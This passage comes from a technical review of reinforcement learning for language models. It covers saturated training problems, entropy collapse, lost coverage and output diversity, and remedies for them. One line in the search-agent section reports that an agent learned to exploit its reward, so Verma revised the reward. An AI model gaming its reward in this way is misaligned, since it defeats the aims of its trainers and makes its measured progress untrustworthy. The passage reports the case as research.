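In both the eight-problem and one-problem experiments, most of the improvement came before saturation. For the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Rahman and colleagues found later gains of 0.6 to 2.1 points on three tests, and Wang and colleagues found a later gain of 3.4 points with the sail problem. The exception is the 9.9-point gain with the geometry problem, although Wang and colleagues measured it from step 500 rather than from saturation.

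The entropy bonus could explain much of the remaining difference. The training objective Rahman and colleagues give has a KL penalty but no entropy bonus, and Wang and colleagues also saw little improvement after saturation when they removed theirs. The number of attempts may matter too, since 1,024 attempts at one problem in every step will include failures that a smaller sample would miss. Running the eight-problem experiment with and without the entropy bonus would show whether the bonus is the cause.

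The formatting result also weakens Rahman and colleagues' interpretation that the long rise in Qwen's reward comes from learning reasoning patterns that transfer to new problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points in their experiment, almost the same as the 29.4 points it gained when Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable answer. Rahman and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Llama because the base model didn't reliably follow the required format, so their Llama had less to gain from learning it. The two groups graded their models under different settings, so the similar gains could be a coincidence, but some of the contrast between Qwen and Llama probably comes from answer formatting.

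### Starting from a failed attempt

If rare failures carry the remaining signal, one remedy is to make them more common. Kim and colleagues did this for the 2,147 MATH questions that their model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had failed between one and seven times in 128 attempts. For each question, they cut off one failed solution partway through, had the model continue from this misleading start, and rewarded it if it still reached the correct answer. They tried nine cutting points per question and kept the one from which the model succeeded closest to half the time.

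In a group of 16 rollouts from the original question, all 16 succeed between 41% and 88% of the time, depending on how often the model fails that question. If the rollouts begin from a starting point where the model succeeds half the time, all 16 receive the same reward in only about one group in 33,000.

| Training data | Average accuracy on five math tests |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH questions | 40.9% |
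| The 2,147 rarely failed questions | 40.7% |
| The same questions, starting from failed attempts | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new questions of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

This remedy had the best-controlled test, because the third and fourth rows use the same questions and differ only in where the rollouts start. The method did slightly better than collecting new problems. It also didn't depend on careful tuning, since cutting every failed solution in half, without measuring success rates, gave 44.3%.

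The third row suggests that relying on rare failures alone is risky. The model barely improved, even though at least one group in ten should have contained a failure at the start of training. The training method, Dr. GRPO, may be part of the reason. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a lone failure among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of −0.94, compared with −3.87 under ordinary GRPO.

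The model learned, in part, to rely less on the text it was continuing. When Kim and colleagues gave it the first 30% of wrong solutions to 131 test questions, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model, so it had become better at recovering from errors. But it had also become worse at building on correct work. Its accuracy rose by only 12.1 points when it was given the first 30% of correct solutions, compared with 20.0 for the original model.

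Training on the same starting points brought no further gain after step 600. Collecting fresh failures from the improved model and training on those raised the average to 45.0%. Adding the MATH questions that the model failed more often lowered the result to 42.3%, possibly because many of those questions soon became saturated too. Finding the failures takes a lot of compute, because the model must attempt each question 128 times before training starts.

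### Sampling less likely words

*Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model generates its rollouts. Its method, Mixed-CUTS, produces half of each group by ordinary sampling. For the other half, it takes the most likely tokens at each position, drops any below a probability threshold, and picks among the rest with equal chances. A token with a probability of 10% can then come up as often as one with 80%. The opening of each solution uses ordinary sampling so that the model sets up the problem sensibly.

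The mixed group has a reward variance of

σ² = ½(σ₁² + σ₂²) + ¼(μ₁ − μ₂)²,

where μ₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance of the ordinary half, and μ₂ and σ₂² are those of the exploratory half. If all four ordinary rollouts succeed and one of the four exploratory ones fails, the variance is 0.109 instead of zero. Liang and colleagues describe the signal as guaranteed, but the guarantee requires the two halves to earn different rewards. If the exploratory rollouts also succeed, the group is as uninformative as before, however different the solutions look.

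Two Qwen3 models trained on the whole MATH training set were tested on harder problems, including the 30 from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The 4-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 21.5% to 26.6% with ordinary GRPO and to 41.7% with Mixed-CUTS. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 22.8% with GRPO and 28.1% with Mixed-CUTS. Gains outside mathematics were about one point on two broad knowledge tests.

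The large gain on AIME may come more from longer reasoning than from saturation. The average solution peaked at more than 1,800 tokens with Mixed-CUTS but leveled off at about 1,200 with GRPO. Qwen3 models have a "thinking mode" for long reasoning, which Liang and colleagues switched off during training. With that mode on, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% on AIME 2025 before this training, almost the same as the Mixed-CUTS result. Mixed-CUTS may therefore have restored a way of reasoning that the model already had. That would still be useful, but the model would not have gained new knowledge from solved problems.

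### Asking for wrong answers

Yang and colleagues used a stricter setting, keeping only MATH problems that a model solved in all eight trial attempts. In each all-correct group, they replaced two of the eight rollouts with wrong solutions, which the model wrote when asked to solve the problem incorrectly. Each of the six correct solutions then has an advantage of +0.58, and each of the two wrong ones has −1.73. They also tested Mixed-CUTS on the same data. The table gives average scores over eight tests of math, general reasoning and instruction following.

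| Model | Before training | GRPO | Mixed-CUTS | Constructed wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.15 | 28.93 | 30.91 | 31.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.76 | 38.74 | 36.79 | 41.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.98 | 24.97 | 17.35 | 25.63 |

Mixed-CUTS helped the smallest model but did worse than plain GRPO on the other two. On AIME 2025, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 10.73% with Mixed-CUTS, 27.40% with GRPO and 13.13% before any training. Liang and colleagues trained on all of MATH, including the problems their models still failed, so this is not an exact repetition of their experiment. But a method for saturated data should do at least as well when all the data is saturated, so the result is strong evidence against Mixed-CUTS as a general remedy.

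Training with constructed wrong solutions gave the highest average score for all three models. For Qwen3-4B, the eight scores totaled about 20 points more than with GRPO, but about 18 of those points came from a graduate-level science test and two instruction-following tests, and the total for the four math tests was slightly lower. GRPO had reduced the science score from 38.89 to 31.31, so the gain on that test came mainly from avoiding this loss. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, more than half the gain over GRPO came from math.

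How the wrong solutions were constructed mattered more than the reward difference itself. Yang and colleagues also tried keeping a correct solution and changing only its final answer, which gives exactly the same advantages. The average score fell to 27.70 for the smaller Qwen model and 33.38 for the larger one, both below the models' scores before training. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so this version penalizes correct reasoning because the final answer was changed. Having the model continue from part of a solution toward a chosen wrong answer worked better, but still did worse than GRPO on the larger model.

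Training Qwen3-4B with plain GRPO raised its AIME 2025 score by 14 points, even though the model had seemed to solve the training problems every time. Eight correct attempts at a problem are weak evidence that the model always solves it, so some of these problems must still have produced failures during training.

The method also helped when solved problems were only part of the data. With 40% of the problems solved in advance, it raised one model's average from 37.97 to 39.78. In a separate run, Yang and colleagues kept checking for newly solved problems. By step 80, they had found 443 more and added them to the set that received wrong solutions.

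All these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, and nearly all the training problems were mathematical. Kim and colleagues tested only one model and point out that their method would be most useful for far stronger models, which have few unsolved problems left to train on. Most runs were also short. Yang and colleagues, for example, made only two passes over their data. None of the studies trained the resulting model on an unrelated task, so a recovered learning signal isn't evidence that the network kept its plasticity.

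### Does saturation itself cause mode collapse?

In Liang and colleagues' baseline run with ordinary GRPO, the entropy of Qwen3-4B stayed between about 0.20 and 0.25 throughout training. Coverage improved, with pass@16 rising on all five tests, for instance from 48.0% to 57.9% on AIME 2025. These results don't support their claim that vanishing advantages drive a policy into mode collapse. The solutions may have been repetitive, but they didn't become more so by either measure. The theory predicts this, because a group with zero advantages leaves the policy unchanged, so flat entropy is evidence of stalled learning.

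The overtraining study provides stronger evidence. Between the fifth and the last of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 20 passes over MATH, average accuracy on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. To find out which problems caused the drop in pass@256, the researchers trained separate models on problems grouped by number of successful rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the untrained model's level on difficult tests. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the drop tended to be larger at higher success rates.

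The study used a different update rule, which explains the apparent conflict with the claim that a solved problem can't narrow the policy. It rewarded a correct answer with +1 and a wrong one with −1, without subtracting the group's average. A group of eight correct rollouts therefore all get a positive push, while GRPO would give them none. These pushes cancel out on average, but they let the policy drift toward the solutions that happened to come up, as also happens with a critic that predicts too little reward.

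Leaving out the fully solved groups tests this directly. With a version of the rule that gives successes less weight than failures, 20 passes of training on all groups lowered pass@256 by 4.8 points on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and by 3.0 points on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems. Without the solved groups, the losses shrank to 0.9 and 0.7 points. Most of the lost coverage therefore came from continuing to reward problems the model already solved. However, single-attempt accuracy was 2.0 and 6.3 points lower without these groups than with full training.

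*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found a matching pattern. Training only on correct rollouts made entropy fall rapidly, while training only on incorrect ones kept it higher. A solved problem yields only correct rollouts, and a rule with no baseline reinforces all of them. Some methods for getting around uninformative groups carry the same risk. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares each prompt's average reward with the batch average, and gives this comparison the most weight when the prompt's rollouts agree. Every rollout of a prompt that always succeeds then has a positive advantage, which restores a gradient but again reinforces whatever the policy happened to write.

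GRPO avoids this problem because solved groups drop out of the update automatically, but it can still cause narrowing. In the overtraining study, GRPO lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 53.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2025, a drop of two problems out of thirty on the latter. The reward signal behind these losses can only have come from groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

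## Records of training runs: falling entropy and stalled exploration

In most logged training runs, reward rises and entropy falls, quickly at first, and then both level off. Cui and colleagues recorded this pattern in eleven open models from four families, which they trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had dropped by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. Researchers can't tell from such logs whether the loss of entropy stops further progress or just happens at the same time as the slowdown. To investigate this, they have kept entropy constant, raised it, and restarted stalled runs.

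### A formula for performance and entropy

Cui and colleagues fitted their runs with the formula

R = −*a* e^H + *b*,

where R is test performance, H is entropy, and *a* and *b* are positive constants estimated from the data. According to *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), *a* measures how efficiently a model converts entropy into performance. At zero entropy, e^H equals 1, so the formula predicts a ceiling of *b* − *a*. The gain still available at entropy H is *a*(e^H − 1). A policy that has used up its entropy therefore has nothing left to gain, however long training continues.

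The formula agrees with the logged percentages. If entropy starts at 0.3, the formula gives 76% of the total gain by the time 73% of the entropy is lost. But a straight line would fit almost as well, because e^H is nearly linear between 0 and 0.3. Two curves that change quickly and then level off at the same pace will fit such a formula even if neither affects the other. Reward and entropy also share a cause here, since an update that makes a correct answer more likely usually raises reward and lowers entropy.

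Average entropy can even fall because the mix of right and wrong answers has changed. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy that trainers usually log into two parts:

H = *p* H₊ + (1 − *p*) H₋,

where *p* is the share of correct rollouts, and H₊ and H₋ are the average token entropies of correct and wrong ones. Wrong rollouts had the higher entropy in all twelve cases they compared. The difference remained clear in ten of them when they looked only at questions with at least eight rollouts of each kind. Suppose the values are 0.2 for correct rollouts and 0.4 for wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, average entropy drops from 0.30 to 0.22, although the model has become no more certain within either kind.

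Experiments that change entropy directly are better evidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* measured a model's entropy before training, then used an adjustable bonus to keep it near that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and passed that of a model trained without the bonus, whose entropy collapsed. The formula predicts no such rise when H is constant. As Cui and colleagues present it, the formula describes runs in which nobody intervenes, and its ceiling applies only to those runs.

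Entropy can also change when rewards carry no information about correctness. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* includes runs with random rewards, in which changing the clipping limits still raised or lowered entropy.

Low entropy doesn't rule out good performance either. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters using six methods. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, yet the smaller model solved 61.0% of MATH-500 and the larger solved 71.0%. Another method did better at the larger size, reaching 77.2%, but the methods' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy at either size. They ran each method only once, so small differences between methods mean little. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites work in which researchers minimized entropy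 and saw performance improve. The level of entropy is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can still learn.

### A search agent in five versions

Verma kept records of a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching over several turns. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The logs give only these start and end values, and Verma interpolated the curve between them. Verma reports that the agent settled into habitual queries and phrasings. As its rollouts became alike, their rewards stopped differing and learning stalled. The run still looked healthy from outside because nothing crashed.

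Verma treats entropy collapse and uninformative groups as two signs of the same failure. They may well have occurred together in this run, but either can occur alone. For example, an agent that gives a different wrong answer every time has high entropy but no differences in reward.

The second and third versions added an entropy bonus. A small bonus didn't stop entropy from falling, while a large one rewarded the model for being uncertain until it wrote incoherent text. Verma found no setting that worked throughout a run, and suggests that a constant bonus can't balance a pressure that changes during training. The fourth version instead raised the upper clipping limit, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster. This delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

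The fifth version kept the raised limit, dropped the bonus and added Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues. Clip-Cov excludes from the update some of the tokens whose probability and advantage are both high. According to the covariance rule, these tokens are a main source of entropy loss. Verma set the excluded share to 0.02% of tokens. Entropy oscillated around 0.73 with shrinking swings and had drifted toward 0.64 by step 750. Verma first recorded an equilibrium at 0.73 and later corrected it.

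The sequence is a useful record of failures but a weak test of Clip-Cov, because Verma also revised the reward between versions after the agent learned to exploit an earlier reward. Entropy also stayed high in a comparison run without Clip-Cov, although accuracy rose and fell, so something else may have prevented the collapse.

The accuracy gains are uncertain too. Between steps 500 and 750, the fifth version gained 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points on two question sets. The validation tests had about 36 questions each, so these gains amount to roughly three and two questions. When Verma retested the step-750 model on 500 questions per set, its scores dropped from 66.7% to 55.6% and from 41.7% to 35.0%. The fifth version was still the best of its family.

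### Telling convergence from premature collapse

A policy should lose some entropy as it masters a task, and in some of Verma's later runs low entropy accompanied better results. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines entropy and performance together. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions on the web, using text and images, over up to 75 turns. In such a long attempt, an early choice determines which sources the agent reaches, so a small loss of variety at each turn can keep the agent from trying whole lines of search.

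Their rule compares the current moving averages of entropy, H̄, and answer score, *ā*, with the averages *w* updates earlier. It signals a collapse at update *u* if

H̄(*u* − *w*) − H̄(*u*) ≥ δ_H and |*ā*(*u*) − *ā*(*u* − *w*)| ≤ δ_a

on several checks in a row. Entropy must have fallen by at least δ_H while the score has moved by no more than δ_a. The score leaves out the bonuses and penalties for search behavior that are part of the training reward, because these could hide a plateau.

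After a collapse, the researchers restored the model and optimizer from the step-20 checkpoint, strengthened the entropy bonus, and cut the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher on validation than the original. Both runs continued from the same checkpoint, so the original serves as a control, and the comparison suggests that the agent could learn more than it had at the plateau. But this is one pair of very short runs, with the reported model taken from step 25. The bonus and the learning rate also changed together, so either could have made the difference.

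The rule alone can't distinguish collapse from mastery, because a model that has finished learning a task also has lower entropy and a flat score. Tai and colleagues call a collapse premature if it comes while reward is still below the level the agent could eventually reach, but nobody knows that level in advance, so the restart is part of the diagnosis. If reward rises again once the policy has more variety, the plateau was premature. If it doesn't, either the model had mastered what it could or the restart failed to produce useful variety.

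Restarts are slow. In this project, collecting the rollouts for one step took about 25 minutes on average after the first five steps. Quicker checks can come first, such as the shares of all-correct and all-wrong groups and the model's results on new problems. Changes in behavior can also give an earlier warning than reward. In four failed runs, Verma saw the number of search turns per attempt spike about 15 steps before reward dropped. Verma suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number as an alarm, but based that threshold only on these runs.

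### Can the untrained model solve more?

Researchers dispute whether training reduces a model's coverage, the range of problems it can solve, which average reward can't reveal. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, across several model families, sizes and algorithms. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models did better with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained all the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

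Suppose a base model can solve 90% of the problems on a test, but succeeds on only 5% of its attempts at each one. A trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 60% however many attempts it gets, while the base model's expected score rises from 4.5% with one attempt per problem to about 90% with 256.

A large *k* also gives credit for lucky guesses, because only the final answer is checked. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Models guess from a much shorter list. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per training question on average, even over many attempts. Some of a base model's lead at large *k* may therefore come from varied guessing rather than sound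 solutions that training has suppressed.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models had too little reinforcement learning and had become too specialized in pretraining. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) cite this reply in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, but their results count against the claim about too little reinforcement learning. They trained models on about 40,000 math problems. Pass@1 improved steadily, but coverage, measured by pass@256, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling as the same training continued.

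Coverage rose in some other runs. Pass@64 rose on one class of problems in the agent run with a flat reward curve, and pass@16 rose under plain GRPO in Liang and colleagues' experiment. These results show that coverage doesn't decline at every *k* in every run, but they don't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, because a model can improve at *k* = 16 or 64 and still fall behind its base model at several hundred attempts.

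### Interference between problems

Nguyen and colleagues explain the loss by interference. When the model takes a small training step on solution *y* to problem *x*, the log-probability of solution *y*′ to another problem *x*′ changes by about

Δ ln π(*y*′|*x*′) ≈ η × *A*(*x*, *y*) × K,

where η is the learning rate, *A* is the advantage and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. If K is positive, the same parameter changes favor both solutions. If it is negative, rewarding *y* makes *y*′ less likely.

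Computing K for a large model takes too much compute, so the researchers measured its effect instead. They collected correct solutions written by the base model and tracked how updates on other problems changed their probability. These solutions became less and less likely during training. Larger drops in probability between two checkpoints also correlated with larger losses in pass@128. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because training can also make these solutions less likely by concentrating probability on one of several correct solutions to a problem, and the model can still solve every problem it could before.

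According to Nguyen and colleagues, problems that the base model already solves often win this competition because they supply most of the successful rollouts. A problem with no successful rollouts supplies no gradient to counteract the interference. Their remedy, SELF, trains only on problems with a low chance of success and adds a KL penalty meant to preserve earlier behavior. With SELF, pass@k rose throughout training instead of falling. This agrees with the overtraining study, where leaving out fully solved groups preserved most of the coverage that would otherwise have been lost. SELF changes both the data and the penalty, so its success doesn't show how much each contributes.

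Song and colleagues looked for the same spread from solved to unsolved problems by counting different answers. They compared the model's attempts during training with the same number of attempts by the base model. For example, ten passes over the data with 16 rollouts per question make 160 attempts at each question. At first, the model in training solved previously unsolved questions faster than the base model. Later it fell behind, and by the end it had solved fewer of the training questions than the base model had.

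The model in training gave fewer different answers on its unsolved questions than the base model did. This is unexpected, because an unsolved question supplies no reward gradient and the KL penalty only pulls the policy back toward the base model. Song and colleagues conclude that concentrating on the answers to solved questions also narrows the answers to unsolved ones, through the parameters they share.

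This is the most direct evidence that narrowing on easy problems can harm exploration on hard ones. However, each average covers only the questions that its own process had not yet solved, so the two sets of questions may differ, which could explain part of the gap. The experiment also counts only final answers, so its results don't show whether the model lost methods that lead to the same answer.

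### Fewer ways of being right

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the loss of alternative correct solutions. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains five kinds of problem with many valid solutions, such as coloring a graph or writing a Python program. A program checks each output and identifies which solution it is, so a change of wording doesn't count as a new solution.

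Counting different correct solutions would favor accurate models, because they produce more correct outputs to count. The benchmark instead uses the chance that two correct outputs are different solutions:

D = 1 − Σ *q*(*c*)²,

where *q*(*c*) is the share of correct outputs that use solution *c*. If a model always gives the same solution, D is 0. If it divides its correct outputs evenly among four, D is 0.75.

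They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each kind of problem with three reinforcement learning methods, using five random seeds. D fell in 14 of the 15 combinations, while accuracy held steady or rose. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the methods, it could do so on as few as 22. Training equally on one stored example of each solution reversed the narrowing. Yu and colleagues, who grouped correct math solutions by strategy, also found some narrowing in every trained model they could assess.

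The most capable models' answers are also highly concentrated. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph problems and sampled eight answers to each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. On Python problems with several hundred valid solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four of them. These figures include no before-and-after comparison, so the concentration could come from any stage of training.

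### Remedies that act on entropy

An entropy bonus is the simplest remedy but the hardest to control. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two failures as Verma: entropy collapsed under plain GRPO and exploded with a bonus, which made the policy unstable. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, the bonus barely changed average accuracy on three math tests (47.0%, against 47.2% for plain GRPO). It lowered pass@32 from 74.0% to 71.9%, so the extra randomness didn't improve coverage either.

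Changing the clipping limits affects rare tokens most. With the usual limit of 20%, the reward stops raising a token's probability once it has gone from 1% to 1.2%, while a token at 80% can reach 96%. Raising only the upper limit, called clip-higher, gives rare tokens more room. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* argues for clip-higher over an entropy bonus. In Li and colleagues' comparison, clip-higher raised pass@32 slightly, to 75.5%, and left average accuracy at 47.4%.

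Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for the training library verl, the methods beat GRPO by 2.0% on average with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

Clip-Cov has been less reliable elsewhere. In the six-method comparison by Yu and colleagues, it gave the smaller model its best average accuracy, but the larger model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. The larger model's answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout then failed, so most groups had no reward differences that the model could use to recover.

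Other methods treat tokens differently according to their entropy. High-entropy tokens, such as "however" or "because", often mark a turn in the reasoning, and *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* trains only on them. Cao and colleagues keep all tokens in the update but apply a KL penalty to low-entropy ones, with a stronger penalty where covariance is high. They also order the training problems from easy to hard, judging difficulty by how much the model's final answers vary. The penalty and the ordering together beat other entropy-based approaches on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

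**Planning the entropy curve.** Entrocraft, from Li and colleagues, keeps entropy within a range that the trainer can change during the run. When entropy is below the range, the method discards rollouts with positive advantages, so the update only discourages failures. When entropy is above the range, it discards rollouts with negative advantages. The best schedule in their tests lowered the range steadily from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2. The table shows average accuracy over 32 attempts per question after training on 100,000 and 400,000 samples.

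| Method | MATH-500, 100,000 | MATH-500, 400,000 | AIME 2025, 100,000 | AIME 2025, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2% | 76.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Clip-higher | 76.0% | 78.8% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 76.5% | 77.5% | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| Entrocraft | 76.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

On AIME, plain GRPO gained nothing from the last 300,000 samples, while all three remedies gained between 3 and 4 points. On MATH-500, clip-higher and Entrocraft gained about 3 points, plain GRPO 1.4 and Clip-Cov 1.0. These results are some of the best evidence that the plateau came from the training method rather than from the limits of the model or its data. At 300,000 samples, Clip-Cov scored 79.7% on MATH-500, slightly ahead of Entrocraft, but then its entropy exploded and its score fell. Entrocraft's advantage depends on the underlying algorithm. In the shorter comparison, it added 6.3 points to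 average accuracy with GRPO but 2.4 with GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

Keeping entropy at a fixed target of 0.5 worked at first but became unstable after 200,000 samples. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of failures. Entrocraft must train only on failures to raise entropy, and a model that usually succeeds produces few. A falling target requires fewer such updates. Because the method depends on failures, it can do little to raise entropy on saturated problems, and nothing when every rollout in a group succeeds.

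**Rewarding unfamiliar answers.** Song and colleagues encourage variety in final answers instead of tokens. An answer the model has already given *N* times to a question earns a bonus proportional to 1/√*N*. This bonus helped the model solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve its test scores, possibly because the model kept returning to answers that had already been marked wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus fixed this. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer given fewer than four times before and negative for one given more than four times.

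The method switches the bonus off when every rollout in a group is correct. Otherwise the bonus would be the only signal left, and it would discourage the model from giving the correct answer because that answer is familiar. This version's average scores over three seeds beat GRPO's on nearly every measure from pass@1 to pass@32, for both a Llama and a Qwen model. The Llama model trained with plain GRPO did worse overall at step 700 than at step 100.

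In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raise a model's entropy before reinforcement learning begins. They train the model to imitate correct solutions to which it assigns low probability. A fuller version also discourages wrong solutions to which the model assigns high probability. Using the same number of teacher solutions as ordinary imitation training, the fuller version raised the average pass@1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 20.2% to 25.6%, and its average at 64 or 128 attempts from 64.0% to 69.4%.

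The advantage lasted through reinforcement learning, after which the two models had a pass@1 of 22.7% and 29.0%. Their pass rates at large *k* fell slightly during this training, to 62.9% and 68.8%. The untrained base model had scored only 42.4% at large *k*, so imitating a stronger model had greatly widened coverage. Reinforcement learning mainly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve.

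## Comparisons of language models before and after preference tuning

Most of the logged runs used problems whose answers a program could check. Preference tuning also covers requests such as "write a poem about coffee", which have many good answers. To study how tuning affects the variety of outputs, researchers sample many outputs from a model before and after tuning, or compare finished models with each other and with people.

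### Measuring diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how much outputs vary within and across prompts. For per-input diversity, they sampled several outputs per prompt, scored how much these differed, and averaged the scores over prompts. For cross-input diversity, they took one output from each of many prompts and scored how much that set varied. A model that tells the same joke whenever users ask for one has low per-input diversity on those prompts, but its answers to other requests may be quite different. A model that uses the same tone in every answer also loses cross-input diversity.

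The score can compare wording or meaning. Wording measures count distinct words and short phrases. Meaning measures usually turn each text into a vector, called an embedding, and calculate how far apart the vectors are.

Counting different words and comparing ideas can give different rankings of how varied two models' outputs are. Suppose one model writes "Time is a river", "Hours flow like water" and "Days drift slowly downstream". All twelve words are different, but the idea is the same. Another model writes "Time is a river", "Time is a thief" and "Time is a healer", which express three ideas with only six different words. The first model ranks higher if we count different words, but lower if we compare ideas.

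In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a fully trained version of it. The wording score for stories rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the trained version, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Other measures count answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. The effective number of answers is 1/C. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a collision probability of 0.82, or about 1.2 effective answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the complement of C among correct solutions, which is the chance that two of them don't match.

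Exact matches are rare in longer texts, so *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same answer. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labeled pairs makes these judgments and agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs.

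Sixteen different wrong answers can score as very diverse on all these measures, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only.

### RLHF against imitation

Kirk and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate reference summaries of Reddit posts. They then applied RLHF with a KL penalty of strength 0.05, and sampled 16 outputs from each version for each of 500 prompts. RLHF improved the summaries, including those of news articles, which the model hadn't been trained on. It also greatly reduced the diversity of outputs for the same prompt and, on some measures, the diversity of outputs across prompts.

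Because the RLHF model started from the imitation model, comparing the two isolates the effect of the reward step. That effect may depend on the task. Kirk and colleagues also compared models trained to follow instructions, and Skobelev and colleagues note that these did not differ meaningfully in diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, adds that the supervised and reward-based steps affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs differently.

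### Base models and their aligned versions

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared a Llama-3.1 base model with four aligned versions, which had been tuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Each model was asked 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The aligned versions favored 7, and their answers were about ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing preference.

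The models also played rock-paper-scissors and a game of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played the best reply to its most likely move, so any predictability lowered the model's score. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
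|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, after reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The three Tulu versions are successive stages of one training recipe. In hide-and-seek, the 70-billion-parameter model lost about 45 points during supervised fine-tuning, another 36 during DPO (which trains directly on preference comparisons), and another 3 during reinforcement learning. Most of the loss therefore came before the model was maximizing reward on its own rollouts.

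*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a stronger effect. Instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when the prompt called for an even choice among options. On some prompts, the top option's logit was more than 14 above the next, giving it odds of over a million to one. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would halve the gap, but the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1.

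### Comparisons with people and between model families

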